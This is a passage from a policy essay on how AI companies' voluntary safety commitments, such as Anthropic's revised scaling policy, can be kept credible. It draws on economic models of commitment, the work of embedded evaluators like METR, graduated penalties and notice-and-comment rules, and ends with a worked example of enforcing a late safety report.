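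Dropping a promise early also loses whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Under the old policy, a team working on safeguards could warn its colleagues that training might stop if the work wasn't finished. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews to motivate people enough without that warning, but Zvi doubts it.

### The grey zone

The argument most specific to AI is about evidence of risk. When Karnofsky and METR developed these policies in 2023, they imagined that tests would at some point clearly show that a model was dangerous, its developer would stop, and governments would have a reason to act. Karnofsky now thinks there is a long stretch in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but nobody can yet make a convincing case that it is high.

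Suppose people accept a model as safe if experts put the chance that it could guide a novice to a biological weapon below 1 percent, but governments will restrict AI only if experts put that chance above 50 percent. A model at 10 percent is in the grey zone between those thresholds. Anthropic's models had entered a real grey zone by May 2025, when the company activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out the danger. They were still in it nine months later, despite a large laboratory trial.

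Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in the grey zone would look alarmist and convince few people of the danger, while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a company can argue more credibly for a general slowdown while it is ahead of its rivals.

This is a good argument against relying on a pause as a warning, but a weaker one against taking precautions. A 10 percent chance of helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction is a strong reason to add safeguards, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

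The grey zone can also make a gradual increase in danger hard to notice. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Zvi, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect if companies no longer have tripwires that halt development. In the example, a developer without a fixed line could move from 10 percent to 20 and then 30 without any single step seeming to require a halt.

### People relied on the promise

Most critics of the rewrite didn't want Anthropic to follow the old policy whatever the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he also thought people should hold Anthropic accountable for breaking a promise, as Zvi reports.

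The critics complain that other people had made decisions because of that promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Zvi quotes, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. He also recalled people who dismissed the risk that China would steal powerful models because Anthropic had committed to preventing it.

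Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but he was surprised by how rarely critics could say who had promised what, and which important decisions had depended on it. According to Zvi, Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and said that many employees had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be.

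Thomas's admission is better evidence than a critic's memory, so some people probably did rely on the promise, though nobody has counted them. A company can still change a bad rule, but people's reliance on it is a reason to give notice first, so that someone who took a job because of a promise can reconsider before it lapses. Many Anthropic employees could see drafts of the new policy for at least three months, but most outsiders learned of it only when the company published the final version.

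### Can a company bind itself?

Habryka also objected that the old promise had never bound Anthropic, since the company could rewrite it at any time. He compared it to the privacy policy of a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages. A week later, the site changes the policy, as the policy allows, and sends the messages to strangers. The user would feel cheated, although the site never violated the policy in force.

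One Anthropic employee replied that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. Violations would include knowingly publishing a misleading Risk Report or retaliating against someone who reported noncompliance. This is a fair description of the rules, but the website in Habryka's example could give its user the same answer.

Karnofsky answered that Anthropic can't revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. A commenter quoted by Zvi objected that this showed only that the commitments had been inconvenient to revise, and that Karnofsky wanted to make revision easier.

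If changing a promise takes a year of internal work, a company probably can't drop it in a panic the week before a launch. That is much less of an obstacle to a company that can see a year ahead that the promise will become a burden. The change also needed approval only from people who belonged to Anthropic or to a body it had created.

The disagreement led Habryka to set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had predicted a substantial chance that they would. By April 2026 the market put the chance at roughly zero, according to Zvi.

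### Does competition excuse everything?

Zvi fears that the behaviour of rivals will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead. There will nearly always be a less careful developer, so a rule that lets a company proceed whenever a rival is worse will nearly always let it proceed. A commenter under Karnofsky's post added that being cautious depends on what a developer does, so one that speeds up to match a careless rival is no longer the careful developer whose lead was supposed to be worth protecting.

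Karnofsky replied that Anthropic hadn't announced it would go ahead regardless of the risk. If it proceeds with a high-risk model, it has to explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. He also rejects the idea that every company would gladly slow down if the others did, because some would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He thinks a pause by one company could still be right in some circumstances. He has described them in a private document, but isn't confident enough in the description to turn it into a commitment.

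These answers don't remove the worry. A Risk Report provides information but doesn't require restraint, and outsiders can't read a private document to judge whether an excuse is genuine. Anthropic could rebut the objection by naming a situation in which it would stop even if a careless rival were just as advanced, but the conditions for delay in its current policy don't include one.

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is somewhat better evidence than its policy. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, apparently without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks may not be long enough to count, but the delay shows that Anthropic won't use its rivals as an excuse every time it could.

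### Were escape clauses always part of the design?

Karnofsky also argues that nobody should have read these policies as unconditional, because escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning. He is right about the general idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which he helped to write, warned that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested that companies write some flexibility into their policies.

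Early supporters also didn't think voluntary promises would be enough. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that regulation was the most realistic approach to a large risk. Karnofsky warned in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer that, in the long run, voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

METR's proposed escape clause was demanding, though. A developer could use it only if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptably high risk and had exhausted every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that applied to everybody, including itself.

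Karnofsky goes further and says that Anthropic's own policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2023 text doesn't support this, since its emergency clause didn't cover ordinary competition and it ruled out rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates and called its main requirements "difficult, binding constraints". It also described the measures as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" in a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The broader clause about rivals first appeared in October 2024, as Williams and Freund also point out. Readers in 2023 therefore had fair warning from METR's proposal but very little from Anthropic's policy.

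Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the 2024 clause. Karnofsky concedes that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and partly because he didn't expect using the clause to alarm anyone.

### What should an exception cost?

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, which by its own account would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer this last option, because they think honesty about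 constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

Honesty helps, because people can plan accordingly. But the temptation to misuse an escape clause depends on the penalty for using it, and economists have studied how large that penalty should be.

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann considered a government that appoints an independent central banker to keep inflation low. The government will later be tempted to create inflation to boost employment temporarily, so overruling the banker shouldn't be easy. But a severe shock, such as a sudden jump in oil prices, may justify a departure from the banker's usual policy. Lohmann showed that the government does best if it can overrule the banker but faces a limited penalty for doing so. Overruling would be worthwhile only in a severe crisis, and the banker then changes course just enough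 to prevent it. The government in Lohmann's model therefore never uses its power, which shows that an escape clause can be valuable even if nobody invokes it.

A safety rule could work similarly. Suppose a developer must finish a safety test before it releases a model, and skipping the test would cause $10 million of expected harm to the public. In nine cases out of ten, the public would gain $4 million from getting the model sooner. In the tenth, it would gain $30 million, perhaps because the model fixes a flaw that hackers are exploiting. An early release would also earn the developer $12 million at its rivals' expense, which is no gain to society as a whole. The developer cares about the public as much as about its own profit.

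| Effect of skipping the test ($ million) | Ordinary case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the public | 4 | 30 |
| Harm to the public | −10 | −10 |
| Net effect on the public | −6 | 20 |
| Developer's extra profit | 12 | 12 |
| Total as the developer sees it | 6 | 32 |

If exceptions are free, the developer skips the test every time. Over ten releases, this leaves the public $34 million worse off than a strict rule would. If an exception costs the developer $15 million, it skips the test only in the rare case, and the public is $20 million better off than under a strict rule. Even if the $15 million were wasted, society would still be $5 million better off. Any cost between $6 million and $32 million would have the same effect on the developer's choices.

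The cost of skipping the test should rise with the commercial stakes. If an early release later becomes worth $40 million to the developer, the developer will gain $34 million by skipping the test in an ordinary case, and a cost of $15 million will no longer stop it.

Under a voluntary policy, other people's anger is much of what deters a company from making an exception. Companies would have been reluctant to use METR's clause, because few want to tell a government that their own work is unsafe. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. Zvi replies that the prospect of anger was what enforced the commitments. In the example, a developer that expected nothing worse than an open-minded discussion would skip every test. If Karnofsky is right that nobody would have been alarmed when Anthropic used its clause,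 then the clause was too easy to use. Anthropic could have made it harder to use, for instance by requiring an outsider's approval, instead of removing the general promise.

Sometimes it is better to allow no exceptions. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies people who want to save but expect to be tempted to spend. They may also need the money for reasons nobody else can verify, so anyone who is merely tempted can claim the same need. The best plan always includes a minimum amount of saving. Under certain conditions on how often needs of different sizes occur, that minimum is the only rule. People can save more but never less, even if this is sometimes hard on somebody with a real emergency.

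Outsiders also can't easily check a developer's claim that pausing would give the lead to a more careless rival. The savings model suggests setting minimum safeguards that no such claim can lower, and letting the developer decide how much more to do. As Williams and Freund describe it, version 3.0 has roughly this structure, because Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and makes stronger protections depend on what they do. But Anthropic set the minimum at the level it had already reached, so the promise prevents it from weakening its protections but doesn't require it to strengthen them as its models become more dangerous.

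In both models, whoever writes the rule knows roughly which situations may arise and how likely they are. Nobody writing AI policies in 2023 knew this. That is a reason to set firm minimums for dangers people already understand and to make rules about other dangers easier to revise.

### How to tell a correction from an erosion

In the example, the developer wants to skip the test whether or not it has a good reason, so outsiders can't infer from its enthusiasm that an exception is justified. The same is true when a developer wants to revise a rule, so outsiders need signs that don't depend on the developer's good faith.

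The timing and direction of a change help show whether it is justified. A company is most tempted to weaken a rule when a profitable release is waiting, so it has less reason to fool itself if it revises the rule long before the rule takes effect. If the people who wrote the rules simply knew too little, some of their corrections should make the rules stricter. If each correction were equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, three in a row would all loosen them only one time in eight. But people who had deliberately made their rules too strict would loosen them more often.

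A correction should also rest on something people have learned since they wrote the rule. For example, Anthropic could learn only by trying that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. A difficulty that everybody could foresee is a much weaker reason for a change. Somebody who promises to help a friend move house can't fairly back out because the furniture is heavy. Who decides also matters, because a person who gains nothing from a looser rule will approve fewer bad revisions.

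These tests give the following results for Anthropic's removal of its general promise to pause:

| Test | What happened in February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Perhaps two years before the hardest security requirements would apply, but just as a lower threshold came close | Mixed |
| Direction | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Mostly erosion |
| New evidence | Nine months in the grey zone, and experience with ASL-3 | Partly correction |
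| Foreseeable cost | Anthropic knew in 2023 that a pause would be expensive and that rivals might not join it | Erosion |
| Who decided | Anthropic's leaders and board, after consulting the trust it had created | Erosion |

The lower threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level AI researcher, which Anthropic could barely rule out by then. The rewrite no longer required Anthropic to make what Williams and Freund call an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level, although the new Risk Reports may cover some of the same points.

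Karnofsky's account makes the downside look especially foreseeable. He says even when he first promoted these policies, he thought a company couldn't protect its weights from governments if powerful AI arrived very soon. He still supported the requirement because he hoped people would agree that the goal was desirable, start working towards it and figure something out later. He also says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

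Anthropic therefore had good reasons to rewrite its thresholds and security requirements, but weaker reasons to remove its general promise to pause. The grey zone made it harder to know when the promise applied, but no harder to pause. Anthropic's main reason for removing the promise was the fear of falling behind less careful developers, a danger METR had described in the same month Anthropic made the promise.

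## How can a rule be enforced early and still be corrected?

A company that thinks a safety rule is mistaken can follow it while arguing for a better one. This is hard when the people who want relief from the rule also decide what it means, as happened at NASA and Anthropic. Several methods help keep enforcing a rule separate from rewriting it. Most are much older than AI, so people in other fields have already learned how they fail.

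### Finding out about a breach

Employees are often the first to know that their company has broken a rule. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. But of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with very different duties.

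A channel for reporting noncompliance needs a ban on retaliation. The ban fails if it protects reports to too few recipients, as California's does by leaving out outside evaluators. The channel can also fail if managers treat every report as bad news. In a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This is only a correlation, but if a developer's staff report nothing for a year, its channel probably isn't working.

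A company can also keep a public log of its breaches, listing the rule, date, cause and fix for each. Anthropic published a one-off list of four lapses in 2024. A regular log would help outsiders tell whether a late test was an isolated lapse or part of a pattern, but the company chooses what to include.

Outsiders can make omissions risky by checking only a sample of a company's obligations. If a company hides two breaches and an evaluator examines a random half of its obligations, the evaluator has about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one. The penalty for a breach the company hides should be much larger than for a breach it logs, to encourage reporting. Aviation regulators are lenient with pilots who report themselves for the same reason.

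### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. They can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in those categories. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

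OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it said that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after a launch can't influence it.

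METR's access to Anthropic has already been useful. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in the private version of the same report, which METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

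The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions in another Anthropic report justified on balance. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the missing evidence, Anthropic's head of UK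 and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined to provide it but accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they report to a regulator that can see the evidence and punish the bank. METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, has no such regulator behind it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

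METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the process, including a decision to offer them a "silent exit option". METR runs on donations, but says that companies have also given it access to models and credits for using them.

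Still, METR does criticise its hosts. In May 2026, it wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). The greater danger seems to be that a company will share less next year and nobody will be able to stop it.

Money could also compromise evaluators. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A shared investment of that size could make Accenture reluctant to offend Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to fund such work or what evaluators should be able to see.

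### A small penalty that always comes

The response to a breach should be proportionate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that they usually punished a first offence lightly and repeat offences more harshly. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers paid small fines for taking water out of turn, even in droughts when the water could save a crop.

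Ostrom reasoned that an offender who gets a small fine learns that somebody noticed, and everybody else is reassured that they aren't the only ones obeying. A large fine can make someone with an unusual problem resent the rule.

One of her examples, from the political scientist Margaret McKean's research in Japan, shows how a community can enforce a rule that may be wrong. Villagers cut poles in a closed forest before its opening date because they needed them to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village still penalised them, but only by asking for a donation to the local school. It could treat what they did as a violation without having to claim that the date was sensible.

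The farmers and villagers could watch each other and had to go on living together, which makes mild penalties more effective. Competing companies that work in secret need the threat of harsher ones. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company won't cooperate, moves up to a warning, a fine and eventually the loss of its licence. Most companies should never get far up the pyramid, because knowing they could lose their licence makes them listen to persuasion.

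The pyramid fails if the regulator never escalates to harsher penalties, perhaps because its officials have become too friendly with the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and to be able to sue when it doesn't act. The pyramid also fails if steps are missing. California can sue a developer, but a lawsuit is poorly suited to a report that is a few days late.

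Under both zero tolerance and a graduated system, the enforcer responds to every breach. A graduated system allows a light penalty for a small first breach, whereas zero tolerance requires a severe one. A severe first penalty leaves the enforcer little room to escalate and tempts people to ignore breaches when the penalty seems absurd. It can also remove the reason to limit the damage. A company that owes a flat $1 million for any late report loses nothing more by waiting another month, whereas one that owes $20,000 a day has a reason to hurry.

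### Pledges in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when penalties can make safety pledges work. In the model, two developers race for a large prize. Each either always takes precautions, which costs money and slows it down, or never does. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

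Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and brings a 50 percent chance of disaster. With the model's main settings, and leaving out small amounts of running income and costs, each developer can expect these rewards per unit of time:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Developer skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

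Each developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both took them. At this speed, that conflict exists when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, the developers earn more as a group by skipping precautions. Above it, developers tend to take precautions without enforcement.

Han and colleagues then let the developers agree in advance to take precautions. Either can refuse without being punished. If one agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. Over time, developers copy whoever does best. In the lower part of the conflict range, developers that kept the agreement and punished cheats became the most common type. Rivals gained no advantage by refusing, because these developers then skipped precautions too. Cheats could survive if punishment did them little harm compared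 with the harm it did the punisher.

In Han and colleagues' model, developers that openly refused the agreement became the most common type when the risk was low. The researchers count this as a benefit, because penalties for everyone would have discouraged useful innovation. But a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it, so skipping precautions can look best for the group even when it brings a 30 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster could kill bystanders, developers should not be free to refuse.

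The model also assumes that cheating is always visible and that a developer either keeps its pledge or breaks it completely. It supports having someone who can punish broken pledges, but it can't show whether punishing a small breach prevents a large one.

AI companies are unlikely to slow themselves down to punish a rival, but recruits may put some pressure on them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and claims those companies then become much more interested in it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries a little that candidates may name a practice mainly to show they would fit in.

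### Changing a rule without escaping it

The simplest way to protect a rule is to publish a redlined version that marks every word added or deleted. Anthropic already publishes comparisons between versions of its policy. But few people read a long comparison, so the company should also list every duty it has removed. Its March 2025 summary did not mention that it had dropped its promise about ASL-4.

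Readers also need time to object. Since 1946, American agencies have generally had to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Agencies can skip these steps for good cause, and they often do. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules over eight years without first publishing a proposal.

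An AI company could promise 30 days of notice and comment before weakening a rule, but remain free to tighten one immediately. An outsider should decide which changes count as weakening, since companies can call almost any change a clarification. In a real emergency, the company could weaken a rule immediately, but the change would expire unless it passed the same comment process.

A company could also promise not to weaken a rule while applying it. The Twenty-seventh Amendment, which James Madison proposed in 1789 and which was ratified in 1992, similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. A looser safety rule could likewise apply only to models whose training begins after the change. Under such a rule, Anthropic's narrower security standard of May 2025 would not have covered Claude Opus 4. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would stay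 in force for one more model, so an escape clause would still be useful.

Expiry dates force people to reconsider a rule, but they can also let a good rule lapse because nobody acts to renew it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Expiry dates are safer on exceptions. If NASA's waivers had lapsed after a year, somebody would have had to defend each one again. A safety rule can instead have a review date and remain in force until the company adopts a replacement.

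Finally, loosening a rule should require approval from someone who doesn't profit from the change. Anthropic's leaders only have to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. Giving an independent body a veto would be a stronger check, but it may lack the information to judge a technical change, or may refuse too many changes because the delay harms others. Requiring a written decision within a few weeks would reduce both problems, since outsiders could then criticise the reasons.

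### Rehearsing a pause

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because it had failed to update one of its eight servers. Its engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made it worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission later faulted the firm for lacking adequate procedures for such an incident.

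Hospitals provide better evidence about rehearsal. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, staff rehearsed what to do when a baby's shoulder lodges behind the mother's pelvic bone during birth. Tim Draycott and colleagues (2008) found that injuries in such births fell from 9.3 percent to 2.3 percent after the training. But Erik Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) found no clear improvement in newborns' condition in a randomised trial of emergency training in Scottish maternity units. Rehearsal may work best when staff practise a specific task and their own hospital takes the training seriously.

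A drill also achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. Many of the resulting plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

An AI developer could rehearse a pause by stopping a real training run for six hours every quarter. Staff would find out who can give the order at night, whether every AI agent stops, and how quickly they can restart from a saved copy. They could also practise a rollback by moving some customers to the previous model. The four pauses would take 24 hours a year, or less than 0.3 percent of training time. An evaluator should choose the day, because staff can prepare too well for a drill they expect.

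This would be worthwhile, given that OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own test. It would also provide some of the practice described in claim (c) by letting people build skills before they urgently need them. But stopping for six hours doesn't show that a company's leaders would accept a six-month delay. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 is a better rehearsal of that decision, especially if the company publishes what it learned.

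### Who would enforce Amodei's proposals?

These devices are unreliable if a company can withdraw them. In the essay announcing that training delay, Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of development. Evaluators would look for problems, and the government could block risky training. He wants states to be able to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow the new law.

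Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. After Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked whether AI companies should police themselves and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

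These criticisms are a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but weaker objections to state-backed embedded evaluators. A legal right of access would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Evaluators would also need somewhere to send evidence they can't publish. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could receive it without helping Anthropic's rivals.

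The regulator would need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about another proposed framework, which requires a government test before release. The testing agency can't block a release, and a developer may go ahead if the agency misses its deadline, so an overworked agency would have little power. The Institute also warned that the US government still hadn't decided which cyber incidents companies must report under a law passed in 2022.

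The law should also change who chooses and pays the evaluators. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers hire at least one qualified evaluator themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests a better arrangement. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories reduced their pollution.

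Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. Better enforcement wouldn't solve that problem, because the standard would still be weak even if a regulator enforced it perfectly.

### A safety report three weeks late

Suppose a developer has promised to publish a safety report on the day it releases a model. It releases one on 1 March without a report. An employee notices and raises it through the internal channel. The officer in charge of the policy confirms the breach the next day and enters it in the public log, with a promise to publish the report on 22 March.

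An embedded evaluator then checks whether the company finished its safety tests before the release. If it didn't, the missing report is a sign of a much more serious breach, and the company should restrict the model until the tests are finished. Here, the records show that the tests ended on 24 February and the model passed. The company publishes a two-page summary of the results on 5 March so that users don't have to wait for the full report.

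The company explains that the people who write its reports were busy with the launch and that a technical appendix took longer than expected. It doesn't call the release "experimental", as Google did. It publishes the full report on 22 March and assigns two more people to the next one. For a first breach that the company admitted, this is enough. A repeat would bring a stronger response:

| What happens within a year | Response |
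|---|---|
| First late report, which the company logs itself | Public explanation and a repair |
| Second late report | Outside review of the process, at the company's expense |
| Third late report | The next release waits until the evaluator has the report |
| A late report that the company tries to hide | A daily fine, and the evaluator informs the regulator |

California could already seek a penalty for the first breach under SB 53. A letter from the attorney general asking the developer to explain and fix the breach would be more proportionate, and would not suggest that the state accepts late reports.

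Staff also think the rule is partly wrong, because the appendix is of little use to the public on the first day. On 29 March, the company proposes to publish the main report on release day and the appendix within 30 days. Because this change would weaken the rule, the company publishes a redlined version and waits 30 days for comments. One commenter points out that the appendix lists the tests the model failed, which users need immediately. The company moves that list into the main report, and an independent reviewer approves the change on 10 May.

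The new rule applies only to later models, so the report for the March release stays in the log as three weeks late. The company releases its next model with the main report on 15 June and publishes the appendix on 10 July. The evaluator checks both dates and closes the entry.
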